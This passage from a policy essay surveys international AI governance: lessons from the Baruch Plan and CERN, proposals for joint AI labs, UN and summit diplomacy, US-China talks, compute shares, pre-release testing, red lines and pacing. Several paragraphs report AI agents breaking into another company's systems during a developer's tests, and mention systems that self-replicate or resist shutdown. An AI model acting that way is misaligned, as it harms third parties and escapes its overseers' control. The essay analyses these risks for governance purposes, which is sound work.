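Baruch made the veto his main point of dispute. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value to either side. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could only threaten war, which they could do whatever the UN's voting rules were. But the Soviet Union had few friends on the commission, and giving up the veto would have meant letting an American-led majority decide whether the Soviets were guilty of a violation.

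The two governments disagreed more seriously about the order of disarmament, with each in effect asking the other to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information about its resources while the United States still had its bombs. If Washington had then pulled out, it would have lost almost nothing, and the Soviet Union could not have taken the information back. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its entire arsenal before it had any evidence that the checks on other countries worked.

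In November 1945 the science adviser Vannevar Bush had suggested a more gradual plan, starting with the exchange of basic science, then moving to inspections and a step-by-step exchange of information about raw materials and plants. The United States would still have disarmed last, but it would have given something at each stage.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the talks were suspended that November, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, was much weaker than the authority the consultants had wanted. By 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them (Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026)).

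Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and kept negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, as well as any information it could get about the American bomb programme. Wu adds domestic causes. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, which made the bomb more important to American defence. In July Congress banned sharing industrial nuclear information with other countries until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked, which may have made American offers look insincere.

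Still, the United States did officially offer to give up the bomb when it was the only country that had it. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that governments will seriously consider radical plans if a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. In 1946 people had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas AI has so far caused nothing comparable.

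AI would also be harder to put under one owner. The US government owned its nuclear programme, whereas private companies own most frontier AI, and businesses all over the world already use it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from extra nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack. Nobody has found a similar point at which better AI stops being an advantage, so the leading country has more reason to keep improving its AI. However, Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know each other better than those of 1946 did, and have less directly opposed interests.

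### Why CERN was easier to share

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that countries can jointly own expensive research equipment for decades. Scientists conceived it in the late 1940s because no European country could afford accelerators like those in the United States, and because they hoped working together would help reconcile peoples who had just fought a war. At a UNESCO meeting in Paris in 1951, twelve governments agreed to create it. They signed its convention in June 1953 and had all ratified it by 29 September 1954. By 2024 CERN had 23 member states, and more than 13,000 physicists from around the world used its machines.

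Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s, explains its funding rules in a chapter of the Microsoft collection. Each member pays a share of the budget based on its average national income over the previous three years. A cap on each share keeps the richest members from feeling that they are paying for the rest. Members pay in cash, so CERN can buy from the cheapest supplier. At ITER, an international fusion reactor in France, members mostly contribute parts, and firms in different countries have sometimes made sections of the same component. This has caused technical problems and raised costs.

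Governments also like their contributions to be spent on their own countries' firms. CERN may let a firm match the lowest offer for a contract if its bid is within 20% of that offer and its country's firms have won less than their share of CERN's contracts.

Each member sends two delegates to the governing council, usually one official and one scientist, but has a single vote. Changes to the convention, new members and major projects need unanimity. Almost everything else formally needs a two-thirds majority, though the delegates usually negotiate until they agree. Many small countries could therefore outvote the few that fund most of the budget, so in 1991 the members decided that the finance committee's recommendations must also have the support of countries paying 55% of the budget. They later raised this to 70%, so countries that together pay just over 30% can block a recommendation.

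Under the convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Members could easily accept these terms because the research gave nobody a military or commercial advantage. When CERN's physicists discovered a particle called the Higgs boson, no government had a reason to keep it secret. CERN did invent one thing of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web, but gave it away.

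Frontier AI differs from CERN's research in all these respects. Several companies can afford to build it alone, armies want it, and publishing a finished model may give a dangerous tool to anyone who downloads it. Politics affected even CERN, which suspended Russia's observer status after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and decided to let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in 2024.

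### A safety laboratory

Many people have nonetheless called for a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. Some supporters want a public alternative to commercial laboratories, while others want an institute that tests other people's models, more computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build frontier AI.

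The most modest version is a laboratory that only studies safety, such as the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe. It would hire leading researchers and give them large computers and access to companies' models. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says companies may not produce enough of the things that benefit everyone, such as tests of a model's reliability and tools for auditing it. It suggests that a public laboratory could provide these and compare rival firms' models, which no single firm can do. The laboratory would also offer researchers a career outside the big technology companies.

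A safety laboratory would probably not join the AI race, although safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

Access is the main obstacle, as it is for the UN's scientific panel. Chatham House expects that such a laboratory would not have the most capable models itself, and companies would worry that outsiders might copy or leak theirs. Ho and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that researchers can develop many tests with the same online access that customers have. Studying a model's internal workings takes much deeper access, but not necessarily to the newest model. Using older models would protect the most valuable secrets, but researchers would find some new dangers late.

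The laboratory might also hire safety researchers away from the companies where they can do the most good. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers work for both the laboratory and a company. This would keep expertise inside the companies, but researchers with two employers might hesitate to criticise either.

A joint AI laboratory could start work sooner than the comparison with CERN suggests. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building CERN's largest accelerator, whereas an AI laboratory can buy or rent computers and add more later. Llewellyn Smith suggests attaching a new AI organisation to an existing institution, which could handle administration from the first day.

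### A shared model

Many European supporters want a laboratory that builds its own frontier models. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European project costing about €35 billion over three years. The think tank argues that Europe has fallen behind because it invests too little and scatters that investment, and that having its own models would strengthen its economy and security and make it less dependent on foreign suppliers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also called for a CERN for AI. The think tank's *Building CERN for AI* sets out how to organise one, with wide freedom for the researchers.

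A European project would add another competitor to the race. If each competitor has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, as in the earlier example, adding a third raises the combined risk from 19% to about 27%. A project that stayed two or three generations behind the leaders would add much less risk, but it would also give Europe little influence over them. Either way, it would not slow anyone down. As industrial policy, it may still be worth having for hospitals and governments that don't want to rely on an American or Chinese company.

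Ho and colleagues offer a more ambitious defence of shared models, which they admit is speculative. If a neutral coalition had strong AI, other states could have less reason to fear falling behind. The coalition could also use its models to repair weaknesses in power grids and other critical systems, and offer access as a reward for accepting limits. However, a model that can repair those weaknesses can also help an attacker exploit them, so the coalition would have to guard it closely while sharing it widely enough to satisfy its members.

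### The world's only developer

A joint project would not add a competitor if it replaced all the others. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, compares AI development today to a world in which one person constructs each building, without enough time or expertise, and laws or mistrust stop the builders from teaming up. He would like developers to pool their efforts, though he is not sure this is the right overall plan. Maas and Villalobos describe a stricter proposal called MAGIC, in which a single secure facility would do all the world's most advanced AI development and release discoveries only after demonstrating that they were safe.

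With no rival to beat, the project could test for as long as it needed, and the best safety researchers would all work on the same models. It could also protect one set of secrets better than many companies can protect their own.

But whoever controlled the joint project would have extraordinary power, and no competitor could expose its mistakes or offer an alternative. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists protections for a project run by the US government alone, most of which an international project would also need. An expert board would have legal authority to forbid a new training run. Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the risk, so that the people managing it were not assessing their own work, and staff could dissent anonymously through a representative.

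An international project would also have to protect itself from the country hosting it. The planners of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear plants among countries, so that a government that seized one would gain only that plant. Spreading out AI data centres might offer less protection, because seizing just one could give a government a copy of the entire model.

Developing AI jointly also does not settle whether anyone should build such powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* presents the view that no project to build superhuman general-purpose AI should proceed until it is proven not to cause a catastrophe or take control away from humanity. Anyone who accepts this would object to an unsafe international project as much as to an unsafe company project.

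A single developer would still need inspectors to make sure nobody else is building frontier AI in secret. MAGIC's designer therefore combined it with a worldwide ban on training above a compute threshold. Future of Life Institute (2024) published a similar design, in which one facility would carry out all frontier training and a separate agency would monitor everyone else. Only countries that accepted the agency's checks could import large numbers of AI chips.

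A monopoly would make the inspectors' work somewhat simpler. Any frontier training outside the shared facility would be a violation, as uranium mining outside international control would have been under the 1946 proposal, so inspectors would not have to judge whether the training was safe. But they would still have to recognise it, and a data centre that trains AI can look much like one that runs ordinary online services.

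### An agency instead of a laboratory

If governments need an inspecting agency in any case, they could create one without the joint laboratory. Companies would stay separate and keep most of their secrets, and states would only have to agree on a few things that no developer may do. Supporters of this approach think the world lacks enforcement more than it lacks research. Maas and Villalobos report that in 2023 Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

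This argument is persuasive against a new laboratory that would only try to catch up, but weaker against a safety laboratory. Inspectors need reliable tests, and researchers haven't developed some of them yet. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, an inspector can only tell its developer to stop.

An agency could also take too long to become effective. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, became central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997. Maas and Villalobos cite some critics who doubt that states would ever agree to such intense oversight of AI.

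Chesterman and Hall try to avoid this difficulty by proposing an agency with limited powers. The International Artificial Intelligence Agency they called for in July 2026 would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and their list of tasks does not include inspecting developers. Chesterman's earlier design for an agency of the same name was stricter, with a "red line" against uncontrollable AI and gradually increasing penalties for crossing it.

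The milder agency could start quickly, because a network of national AI institutes is already developing shared ways to test models. Chesterman and Hall see AI governance as mainly a contest between governments and private companies, not between East and West. Their agency would lend expertise to governments that lack it, which might help them in that contest, but it could not stop a government that wanted its own companies to race.

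The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to start with a limited institution. Signore Galilei suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than "partial, targeted enforcement". Governments could begin with common tests and incident reports, which require no one to give up a lead in AI, and agree in the founding treaty on how to add inspections later. If they never add them, the agency could make AI look better controlled than it is, so the treaty should at least set a date for deciding whether to do so.

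Ho and colleagues also match functions to aims, and they judge that only monitoring and control of inputs such as chips would clearly reduce rivalry between states. The table applies the arguments above to the main dangers and treats acting as the single developer as a separate job.

| Job | Danger it mainly addresses | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Build consensus** | Rival governments disagree about whether the risk is real | Developers ignore the findings |
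| **Set standards** | Careless development leads to accidents or misuse | States gain an advantage by ignoring the standards |
| **Enforce limits** | States race because they cannot trust each other | Inspectors lack tests for new dangers |
| **Respond to emergencies** | Harm spreads because countries learn of it late | An AI system does irreversible damage before anyone can respond |
| **Research safety jointly** | Developers lose control because nobody knows how to keep it | Developers do not use the results |
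| **Share benefits** | Poorer countries are left out or depend on foreign suppliers | Wider access makes misuse easier |
| **Build all frontier AI in one project** | Developers cut corners to beat their rivals | Whoever controls the project abuses its power |

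## Choosing the members and the forum

Governments have to decide who belongs to an international AI body, whatever its job. A body that inspects data centres achieves little if the country with most of them stays out, but one that includes every country may never agree on what to inspect. By December 2026 governments had tried discussions among all UN members, declarations signed by smaller groups of willing countries, and direct talks between the United States and China, but none of these had produced a binding limit on frontier AI.

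### Everyone at the United Nations

The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Any UN member can join the discussions, but they exclude treaty negotiations and military AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This is a good argument for including everyone, because an AI agent can break into a bank in any country, and most countries have no say in how companies build agents.

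The Security Council is much more powerful because it can bind every UN member with a single vote, without national parliaments having to ratify anything. In 2004, for example, its resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. At that meeting, Guterres warned about hate speech and disinformation, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. On 23 September 2026 the Council met specifically to discuss the safety of frontier AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain,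 which would make it a matter for the Council. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as a briefing, a format that lets members give speeches without deciding anything. The American and Chinese speakers took opposite positions.

Three days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly to consider every option, including a treaty, "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also thought the world might need an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for telephone and data networks. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he considered it too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

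Guterres went further at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, calling on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford them. He wanted the framework developed within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments are not obliged to meet that deadline, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press them to meet it.

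The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said a small state should be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and should make this a condition of buying them. A country could write this condition into its contracts without waiting for a treaty, but the condition would not stop an attack by an AI agent that nobody in the country had bought.

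### What the climate convention cost in time

A framework convention is attractive because governments can join before they settle the hardest questions. The 1992 UN climate convention set the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, created a regular conference, and required countries to report their emissions, but it contained no binding limits.

The Kyoto Protocol added emissions limits in 1997, but only for rich countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that exempted developing countries, including China, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

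| Step | Date | Years after the convention's adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt the convention | May 1992 | 0 |
| They adopt the Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | 5.6 |
| The protocol comes into force | February 2005 | 12.8 |
| Its limits start to apply | January 2008 | 15.7 |
| Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | December 2015 | 23.6 |

The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1992 and 2015, more because nearly every economy ran on these fuels than because of the form of the 1992 UN climate convention. But governments could point to the convention as progress even in years when it did not limit emissions.

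Starting with a framework doesn't have to take long. Governments adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer in March 1985 and a protocol with binding limits in September 1987. A few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. AI also has few leading producers, but it has no obvious substitute and is worth much more to its producers than those chemicals were to theirs.

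Suppose governments met Guterres's deadline with a framework convention in November 2027. The first binding protocol would follow in about May 2030 at the pace of the ozone talks, or in mid-2033 at the pace of the climate talks. If AI systems kept improving at the rate the UN's scientific panel cites, the software tasks they can complete would become roughly 20 to 180 times as long in the 30 months before May 2030. That trend may not last, but a protocol written for the AI of 2027 would probably be out of date by then. Negotiators could save time by putting a few binding duties, such as reporting serious incidents, into the convention itself.

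### Coalitions of willing countries

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 were open only to invited governments. The host, the subject and the list of governments willing to sign changed each time.

| Summit | Governments behind the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
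| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 | No | Yes |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China have signed the same summit text only when it required almost nothing of them. At Bletchley, both acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they promised little beyond further talks. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance said that policies for growth should come before safety. Both the United States and China signed the New Delhi text, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits and contained only voluntary initiatives.

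The most durable product of the summits may be a network of government institutes that test AI models. In Seoul, leaders agreed to form it with institutes from the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, several other countries and the EU, but not China. In July 2025 the members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents for problems such as leaks of sensitive information. Some of the institutes are very small. Japan's has about 23 employees, and Singapore's has a budget of S$10 million a year.

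In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But it survived a change of government in Washington, unlike the official US–China talks begun in 2024, and technical staff can keep comparing test methods while their governments disagree about treaties.

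In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a more ambitious statement and tried to get political leaders to agree to it. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of demonstrated ability, such as giving real help with building a weapon, at which a rule applies.

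Some reports overstate the Call's strength. Garekar describes it as calling for "binding international government oversight", but the word "binding" does not appear in it. The closest it comes is a request that companies' safety protocols include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Governments would have to pass laws to make such tests mandatory, and the leaders who signed did not promise to pass any. They committed themselves only to a direction, so a government that studied the idea of an institution and rejected it could still say that it had done what the Call asked.

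On 9 November some of the same governments joined AI companies in signing a longer text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, developers commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" and to disclose known risks. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Anyone can check later whether that repository exists, but most of the declaration can't be checked this way.

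Other promises leave companies a lot of discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep the promise without changing anything. The text is also more cautious about institutions than the Call. The signatories see value in strengthening existing arrangements for incident reporting and classifying incidents in the same way, but they go only as far as "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" when it comes to anything new.

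| | Finland–Norway Call, as of 21 September | Paris Declaration, as of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments that signed** | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, plus the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
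| **Companies that signed** | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia |
| **Major governments missing** | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan and India | United States, China, Germany and India |
| **Major companies missing** | All | Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer |

Only five countries signed both texts. Two weeks after the Paris signing, French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed what he called the Paris Call for AI Security. If he meant the same declaration, the number of governments that had signed it had doubled. The Finland–Norway Call also remains open to other leaders.

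The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than those of most governments, because they commit two of the world's leading developers even though their own government did not join. But neither Google nor any Chinese company had signed by 9 November, so OpenAI and Anthropic still have the same reason to avoid any promise that would slow them down.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI only lightly, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Berkowitz reports that in September they agreed on the incident channel and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November. The dialogue is supposed to cover AI's risks and benefits.

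Xi and Trump arrived at the September summit with different aims. Xi said that people should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interprets this post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the meeting brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

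They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the official Chinese account does not support this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks" of AI and keep it under human control, but presents this as his own proposal. It records that the two sides agreed on a plan of action for the relationship as a whole, but does not mention guardrails.

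The evidence for an agreement on military AI comes from the American side. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had "agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and reports him saying that both sides agreed to involve a human in launching any major operation.

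An AI system would not be allowed to choose a target by itself if people must take part in every military decision, but if they only have to launch major operations, it could choose every target once a commander had given the order to begin. Bessent also did not define "involved". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

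The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. That may be because the summary is short, but China has confirmed a similar promise before. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official summaries. Until China does the same for the Shenzhen understanding, the only description of it comes from one American official, in at least two versions.

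Direct talks also depend on the rest of the US-China relationship. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. The dispute over AI chips remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said competition would not affect the military understanding. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

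### How much of the world's compute each group covers

A government can restrict AI development through the companies under its laws or the data centres on its soil, so both ownership and location matter. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The remaining 24% or so includes smaller American owners such as SpaceXAI, so countries other than the US and China must own less than that.

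In an Epoch AI dataset from March 2025, about 75% of the computing power of large AI clusters was located in the United States and about 15% in China. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so these shares are rough.

| Members | Share by owner | Share by location |
|---|---|---|
| All UN members | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| The United States and China | At least 76% | 90% |
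| Every country except China | Just under 95% | 85% |
| Every country except the United States | At most 29% | 25% |
| Governments that signed the Finland–Norway Call | Less than 24% | At most 10% |
| Governments that signed the Paris Declaration | Less than 24% | At most 10% |

Without the United States, even a treaty that included every other country would leave out most of the world's AI compute. Adding the United States to the Paris signatories would bring most of that compute into the group. But an agreement that covered nearly 95% of compute and left out China might still fail, because China is the competitor American politicians fear most. In the earlier two-state game, restraint was the better choice only if a state was confident enough that its rival would also hold back, and owning a large share of the chips does not provide that confidence.

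The table understates the influence of some smaller countries. The Netherlands signed both texts and is home to ASML, the only company that makes machines for printing the most advanced chips. Japan, which signed the Paris Declaration, supplies other essential equipment and materials. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a member of the UN, so even a forum for all member states would leave out an essential part of the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Paris Declaration, which extends it to American computers that none of the nine governments controls.

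### The American case against global governance

The US government objects to global AI rules as such. In September 2025 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that "we totally reject" efforts by international bodies to govern AI (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). He repeated the objection to the Council a year later. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

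One reason for this position is security. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Another is sovereignty. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the 2025 speech as a firm statement that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. A defender could add that American voters can remove a government whose AI rules they dislike, but not the head of an international agency.

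The administration is also right to worry about who would write the rules. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so a majority of countries with no frontier developers could impose costs that fall mainly on American companies. Governments that censor their citizens would help decide which AI models count as safe. The administration prefers agreements it can control. In September it obtained voluntary promises from six American companies in the White House Accord, and it made a narrow deal with China on incidents.

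These are good arguments against letting the General Assembly run AI policy, but they are much weaker against an agreement that the United States negotiates with China itself. The Senate would have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and a later government could withdraw from it. A lead over China also doesn't protect Americans from systems built by American companies, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The accord was meant to address that kind of danger, but it gives China no reason to slow down.

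### What China wants

China takes the opposite position on the UN, which its officials call "the main channel for global AI governance" (China Daily, 2026). At the Security Council in 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for an urgent international consensus so that AI would be "for good and for all" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025)).

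China is also building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as a response to the calls of the Global South (developing countries). Representatives of Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the founding agreement on 30 and 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

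None of these eight countries builds frontier models, and none had signed the Finland–Norway Call or the Paris Declaration. China has presented the organisation mainly as a way to help countries develop and use AI. The organisation could give them training and cheap access to Chinese models. It could also give China a group of governments that rely on Chinese technology and may support China at the UN. Such an organisation might do good, but its members other than China have almost no frontier development to restrain.

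China has several reasons to favour the UN. Many developing countries want access to AI more than limits on it, and China can offer them help. The United States is often isolated at the UN, as it was in the vote on the scientific panel. China also has far less compute than the United States, and it objects to the export controls that keep it behind.

China's offer to cooperate may still be sincere, since a country that is behind in a dangerous race may want to slow it down for safety as well as advantage. The Trump administration could test this by asking for something harder for China to give than a speech, such as letting foreign inspectors visit its largest data centres. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination without offering anything of this kind, but Washington had not offered it either.

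### Starting with a few and adding the rest

Governments can use different forums for different tasks. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks in Moscow to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Years of talks in Geneva, some involving many more countries, had failed to produce one. The three powers then opened the treaty to all countries, and more than 100 signed it within months.

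An AI agreement could develop in the same way, with the United States and China agreeing on a limit and other countries joining later. The network of testing institutes could meanwhile work out how to measure dangerous capabilities, which neither power would trust the other to do alone. The UN could open the agreement to every country and give those that will never build frontier models a say in how it works. This approach is more promising than asking all UN members to draft limits, because the two governments with the most to give up would already have accepted the limit.

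France and China refused to sign the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Countries that stayed out of an AI agreement might catch up with its members sooner than people expect. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models beyond a certain level of ability, and another country had a tenth of the compute needed to reach that level. If the cost of reaching it fell tenfold every two years, in line with the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, that country could get there in two years without buying more chips. If it also doubled its compute every year, it would need about 15 months. A country that started with a hundredth of the compute would need four years, or two and a half with the same yearly doubling.

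The United States and China would therefore have perhaps one to four years to bring other countries into their agreement before one of those countries could break the limit alone. The climate talks took longer to get from the convention to the Kyoto Protocol. Washington and Beijing would do better to invite other governments into the talks early, starting with those that could soon afford a frontier model or that supply the equipment for making AI chips.

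## Deciding what the rules would restrict

Countries that write an AI agreement have to decide what it would stop developers from doing. By December 2026, proposals ranged from compulsory tests before a model's release to a worldwide halt that could last for decades. A stricter rule would prevent more harm if countries followed it, but they would also give up more of AI's benefits, and fewer governments would sign.

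Negotiators also have to decide which models a rule covers. They can set a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a given amount of compute, or a capability threshold, which covers models that have demonstrated certain abilities. Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, while the abilities people worry about are hard to measure.

### Tests before release

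At the UN in September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Garekar reports that Balakrishnan compared these safeguards to car brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast. Governments already know how approval works because they require it for medicines and aircraft, and a model that passed could go on sale at once.

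But a check at release can come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, so a rule that applied only at release would probably not have stopped them. A developer can also use an unreleased model for its own research, and thieves can steal it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei would therefore move the checks earlier. Under the plan he published in November, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the model, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports all this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But Lifland expects bitter arguments over individual decisions because the science of assessing AI risk is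 immature.

Aguirre wants governments to license models before development and again before release, and to make companies guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe. If regulators took "guarantee" literally, nobody could get a licence for a highly autonomous system, since the UN's scientific panel found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of one. If they read it loosely, companies might only have to file paperwork.

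### Red lines

A red line is an outright ban on a particular use or behaviour of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree on such bans, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers left the choice of bans to governments but suggested some, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can shut down. In early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

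Governments that disagree about how fast AI should develop may still agree on a few outcomes to prevent. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. A short list of bans would also place almost no burden on most developers.

Bans on uses work differently from bans on behaviours. A government can decide to keep AI away from its nuclear weapons, but it can't make a developer's agents behave by forbidding them to break into other people's computers, because the developer may not know how to prevent it. OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a ban would have made the attack a violation without preventing it. A rule can prevent such behaviour only if it applies beforehand, for instance when tests show that a model is able to escape. The biological weapons convention is also evidence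 against relying on bans without inspections, since the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining.

### Pacing

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development, without stopping it completely, so that testing and oversight can keep up. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" in practice, so opponents attack supporters for things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

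Amodei's November plan targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer, and could also block models that reached a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

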